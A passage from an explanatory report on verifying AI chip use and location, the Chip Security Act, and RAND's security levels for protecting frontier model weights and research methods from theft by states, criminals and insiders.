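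The authors found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that violators could get around the chip features, taps and sensors without substantial further progress. A government that wanted to check an agreement soon would have to rely mostly on people.

### What are the main objections?

Tampering is the most serious problem, because a chip's owner can work on the chip for years in private. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer who reviewed RAND's first paper and a similar one from CNAS, argued that the security would have to be nearly perfect to withstand a determined government. His main concern is whether an attack works on one chip or on all of them. If freeing one chip from its license required $10,000 of laboratory work, freeing the 32,000 chips in the earlier example would cost $320 million. But if the chips all run the same faulty software, an attacker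 who finds the fault once can free them all at little extra cost.

Kulp and colleagues examined likely attacks and ways to protect against them. The 2025 paper is more pessimistic, and says features inside chips will probably have flaws that nobody can repair unless the industry makes a major effort. It proposes putting some of the checks in separate devices, sealing the equipment so that tampering leaves traces, and inspecting a random sample. These measures are reasonable for an agreement that lets inspectors in, but they help much less with smuggled chips, because inspectors don't know where those chips are.

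The mechanisms could also create new security holes. A country could hide spying or sabotage functions in the devices it asks a rival to install, and whoever controlled a licensing system could shut down other people's data centers. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, public designs, take some of the devices apart to check them, and physically limit how much information can leave. They would also require several parties to approve any decision to shut chips off.

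To limit surveillance, the researchers would exempt small users and run the checks so that inspectors learn little more than whether a project passed. They acknowledge that verification could still concentrate information and power. They also recommend against developing better lie detectors for the interviews, because governments could abuse the technology.

Chipmakers worry about lost sales, since foreign buyers may not want a chip that Washington can track or turn off. Rohlf added that the mechanisms would offer no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip had one, and that China was investing heavily in its own chips. Baker and colleagues reply that American companies might earn more if the government could check how chips were used and no longer had to ban sales to whole countries. CNAS similarly recommended exempting chips with agreed security features from new restrictions.

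That reply works for a buyer who would otherwise get no American chips. It is weaker for buyers who can already get them, and for China, whose government kept companies from buying the H200.

Features built into new chips would not affect the chips that companies have already bought. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The world's stock of AI chips is now several times larger. Sensors and some network taps could be fitted to older chips, but precise checks might require one device per chip, or millions in all.

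### Can a chip prove where it is?

Checking a chip's location is less ambitious than checking what it computes, and much closer to practical use. Officials have no reliable way to learn where exported chips end up, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS. The paper identifies methods based on signal delay as the most promising.

A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server measures how long the round trip takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after a 2-millisecond round trip, the chip must be within 300 kilometers, so it may be in southern Malaysia but can't be in China. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

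A slow reply proves little, since the network may just be busy, and a chip that is switched off sends no reply. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key and uses it on another machine. It can't detect remote access either, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them.

Still, location checks need much less new technology than the other designs. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* estimates that they could begin with little delay using functions already on advanced chips, while other mechanisms may need years of research. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which Kulp co-wrote, suggests that honest owners could also use the checks as evidence that their chips haven't been diverted, which would make compliance easier.

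### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which covers chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Eight House members from both parties introduced a House version the same month. Its main requirement is that chips be equipped with location-verification technology before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

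One of its sponsors, the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, is a physicist who has designed chips. Reuters reported earlier that month that he had wanted to go further and stop chips from starting up without a proper license. This would have been close to offline licensing, but the bill as introduced didn't require an off switch.

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser text that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The allowed mechanisms include inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The law's effect would depend heavily on which one Commerce chose, because a smuggler could lie in a company statement but would have to attack the chip to fake its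 location signal.

The Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits, but Rehman (2026) pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could prepare for audits held on a regular schedule. Nuclear inspectors give only short notice for this reason.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" that same month. Nvidia's own engineers seem to have been less doubtful. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," though they put nothing in writing. The CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for the bill, reports that prototypes already work on H100s. Together these accounts strongly suggest that location signals are feasible, but prototypes can't show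 whether the signals would withstand a well-funded smuggler.

By December 2026, the Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law was as part of the annual defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. It was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering adding to the defense act. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense act by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

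On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them. The Chip Security Act is probably among the three, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

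None of these accounts of the bill credits RAND. Location checks are not among the two designs in RAND's 2024 paper, and according to rebuilding.tech, BIS had already named signal delay as a possible condition for chip exports. Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up is closest to RAND's work, but CNAS had published a similar proposal, and Foster knew enough about chip design to have thought of it himself.

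## How secure would an AI data center have to be?

Export controls do much less good if a rival can steal a finished model instead of training its own. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), so $78 million would pay for at least 15 trillion tokens. A thief with the weights can skip the training and run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

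Chips would still matter after a theft of model weights. Heim argues that total compute limits how many people a country can serve and how many AI workers it can run, even if it has stolen the weights. But a thief who wants one dangerous capability needs few chips, because a cluster far too small to train a model can still run it.

### How did RAND match defenses to attackers?

For the full report, Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom were senior staff at leading AI companies. Most of the others came from national security agencies and the security industry. The study covers only theft of the weights, not sabotage or misuse by ordinary customers.

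The researchers listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. Four categories are conventional hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, eavesdropping and similar ways of getting data, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers' products, and recruiting or pressuring employees. Attackers have already used most of these methods against real organizations. Strong defenses in one category don't make up for weak ones in another, because an attacker can steal the weights from a single copy that the organization has forgotten about.

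The experts rated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker. The researchers then used the ratings to build five Security Levels, each meant to stop one class and all the weaker ones:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Largest operation in that class | Main additions to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software updates, multifactor login, limits on access |
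| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, logs of access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, insider-threat program, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights during use, four independent layers |
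| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

Insiders fit this scale awkwardly because they have far less money and skill than a criminal group but already have access. RAND put the two in the same class because stopping either takes a similar investment.

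The ratings describe a single attempt, but the leading states can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. If one of them aimed ten of these at AI companies and each had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be about 65 percent. RAND also assumes that the attacker is usually a foreign state working in secret. Security is much harder in countries where the local intelligence service might be the attacker, which is a concern for American companies that build data centers abroad.

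### What would the higher levels change?

SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, and the experts largely agreed on them. SL3 requires a company to distrust its own staff to some degree. Employees can access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval.

At SL4, the company builds the most important protections into hardware instead of trusting ordinary software. For example, a device could limit how fast data leaves the system that holds the weights. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and 1,000 people are each receiving ten words a second. They need about 60 kilobytes a second in all, and at that speed a thief would take more than six months to copy the model. For a million people, the limit would have to be 1,000 times higher, and a thief who used all of it would need less than five hours. This helps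 explain why some of the experts considered such limits extremely useful while others thought they would fail or get in the way of legitimate use.

SL4 also requires confidential computing, in which the chip protects the weights even while using them. Many experts called this the best next step, although it wasn't ready for large-scale use in mid-2024. Intel reported dozens of vulnerabilities in the kind of chip feature that confidential computing relies on, so it can't be the only defense.

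That is one reason for requiring several layers. If each layer independently stopped half of all attacks, two layers would let through one attack in four, and eight would let through one in 256. Layers that share a supplier or a careless administrator would let through many more.

SL5 adds protections equivalent to those for top-secret intelligence. When a system breaks, engineers must accept the downtime instead of connecting an outside device to fix it. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In a newsletter, RAND recommended steps companies could take right away: giving fewer people access to the weights, setting up insider-threat programs, and hiring outside teams to simulate attacks.

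The security levels are least certain for defending against a state's top-priority operations. Some experts thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder such an operation. Public evidence can't settle the question, because states hide their best attacks and victims may not notice them for years.

### A data center built only to run models

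Two years later, RAND proposed a way to reach SL5 by giving up much of what makes a data center useful. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility that only runs trained models, a task known as inference. It has three main protections:

- **Partitioned systems.** The design divides the facility into separate parts. An intruder who breaks into a part that handles requests would still have to cross into the part that holds the weights.
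- **One-way data links.** A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. It can consist of a fiber with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so that no software fault can reverse the flow.
- **Formally verified components.** Engineers prove mathematically that critical components, including the rules for passing data between parts, behave as specified for every possible input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs that someone tries.

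These protections depend on one another. One-way links can't stop every leak, because the model's answers have to leave the data center and a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in them, so the rules for outgoing data have to be right. Proofs are practical only for fairly simple systems, so there is good reason to leave out every unnecessary feature. Even then, a proof can't detect that engineers wrote the wrong rule or that someone bribed a guard.

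*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes what was probably an earlier stage of this work; Comer works at RAND. Comer and Young started from the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every step the data center could do without, instead of adding controls to a general-purpose design. Their data center has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what anyone can bring in. Users would have to tolerate delays and interruptions.

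The August design has similar limits on connections, software changes and physical access. It would suit few commercial services, because a company with millions of customers probably wouldn't accept slow answers from a model that is hard to update. An intelligence agency might, and RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

RAND believes that such facilities are possible today with proven technology. This conflicts less with its 2024 conclusion than it first appears to, because the earlier report was mainly about systems that stay connected to the internet and use standard products. RAND still recommends detailed design work and prototypes, so its claim is about the available parts rather than a working building. The design also doesn't protect the site where a developer trains the model. If that site is only at SL3, a state can steal the weights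 before they reach the secure building.

### Why is know-how harder to protect than weights?

A thief can also take the methods behind a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the 2024 framework to these methods, which range from new model designs to cheaper ways of running a finished model. With help from 20 experts, they identified 44 kinds of attack in the same nine categories. Six of the attacks are new, and five of those involve watching people, including former employees, or getting them to talk.

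The size of model weights helps protect them, because terabytes are slow to copy. Companies can also keep weights on a few servers. Methods, however, are spread across code, documents, meetings and researchers' memories. Someone could learn the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most language models, by overhearing a phone call.

A leak of AI training methods could be very valuable. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year ahead needs about a third as many chips for the same result. Unlike stolen weights, which provide a single model, stolen methods can improve every model the thief trains later. But the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use the methods, so export controls should reduce their value more than that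 of stolen weights.

The five insight security levels match the same classes of attacker and rely mainly on limiting how much any one person knows. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third introduces formal compartments, and the fourth separates them with encryption so that a planted employee can reach only one. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the suggested measures include on-site living quarters, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work.

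These rules conflict with how AI research works, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Some methods also stay valuable for only weeks before someone else discovers them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let companies decide which secrets deserve protection, and a company could reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its methods.

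### Who should make companies secure their models?

A company pays for its own security, but much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on others. Developers also compete on speed, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind others that don't. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, looked for remedies in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security industry. They compare four options:

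- **Mandatory standards.** Congress would give a new institute in the Commerce Department power to inspect developers of high-risk models, fine them and suspend their operations. This offers the most security, including against states, but costs companies the most. It could also keep small companies out and slow American developers while Chinese ones faced no similar rules.
- **Authorization for federal use.** Only developers that meet the standards could sell to the government. The burden is moderate because companies can stay out, but those that do are not covered, and strict rules might drive more of them away.
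- **Industry certification.** Companies would write the standards and pay outside auditors to check them. The rules would probably be practical but lenient, and a company that refused would risk little beyond its reputation.
- **Voluntary cooperation.** The government would share intelligence, help test defenses and help vet staff. This imposes no requirements, but security would remain uneven.

Mitch and colleagues don't choose among these options, because the right one depends on how dangerous the models are. The federal market is a sensible place to start, since the government could try out standards on its own suppliers before imposing them on everyone. But standards for suppliers alone wouldn't cover a developer with a dangerous model and no interest in federal contracts. A law that required SL5 today would mandate a level of security that no one has yet shown to work for a large commercial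 service.

### Are companies moving toward these levels?

When the interim report came out, Nevo said it was plausible that models would matter greatly for national security within two years, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. In May 2025, within that period, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its latest model might help someone develop biological weapons. It activated stronger protections, which it called AI Safety Level 3. This is Anthropic's own category and doesn't mean the company had reached RAND's SL3.

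Mitch and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have published security frameworks that draw on several standards, including RAND's report. The frameworks differ in when they call for more security and which measures they require. They began as voluntary commitments, but since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. Practice may still lag behind the frameworks. In a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, a group that develops standards for the highest security level, said that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. Storing a leading model's weights this way would not meet even SL2.

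Confidential computing has attracted more practical interest. Anthropic and the security company Irregular published a paper on using it to protect weights and customers' data. A co-author of RAND's 2024 report worked at Irregular when it was called Pattern Labs, so RAND's collaborators are continuing the work as well as a company taking it up.

The levels have also reached the government's standards agency, NIST. NIST (2026) scheduled a July workshop on AI data centers where Thiergart was to present SL5 requirements and RAND's Jair Aguirre was to speak about SL3. That month NIST also published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and gaps in security. The workshop program is good evidence that officials are listening, but NIST has not adopted RAND's levels as a federal standard.

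The SL5 standard was written outside RAND and first appeared in May 2026. It concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, hardware and specialist staff, so that SL5 remains possible by 2028 or 2029. It also identifies areas where private companies may need the government's help. Supply chains are probably one such area, since IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the Commerce Department map those of data centers and discourage buying their components from China.

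### Is the highest level worth the cost?

A developer could lose the lead it is trying to protect if security slows its research. Suppose that a company is twelve months ahead of a rival, that stricter rules would delay its research by two months, and that a theft would erase the whole lead. The rules would be worth it only if they cut the chance of theft by more than about 17 percentage points. The case for stricter rules is stronger if a stolen model could help kill many people, because the harm would be much greater than the loss of a commercial lead.

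RAND mainly answers the worry about productivity by proposing better tools. Researchers rarely need to copy a whole set of weights, so a narrow interface can let many people work with a model while very few can copy its weights. This is convincing for weights but not for methods, which researchers have to understand to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that supporters of strict protection generally accepted that it would be expensive and critics generally accepted the need for it, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost for a particular company.

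The experts who doubt that anything can stop a top-priority state operation may be right. SL4 would still be valuable if it stopped standard operations as intended, because a state that can run more than 100 of those a year can give top priority to only a handful. To steal an AI company's weights, the state would then have to make the theft one of those few priorities. Delaying a theft also helps, since weights lose much of their value once better models appear.

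Waiting for clearer evidence of danger is cheaper in the short run, but secure buildings and supply chains take years to prepare. Companies can limit the harm from misjudging the danger by planning these early and postponing rules that would disrupt daily research. In the meantime, they would have to protect their current models with weaker defenses.
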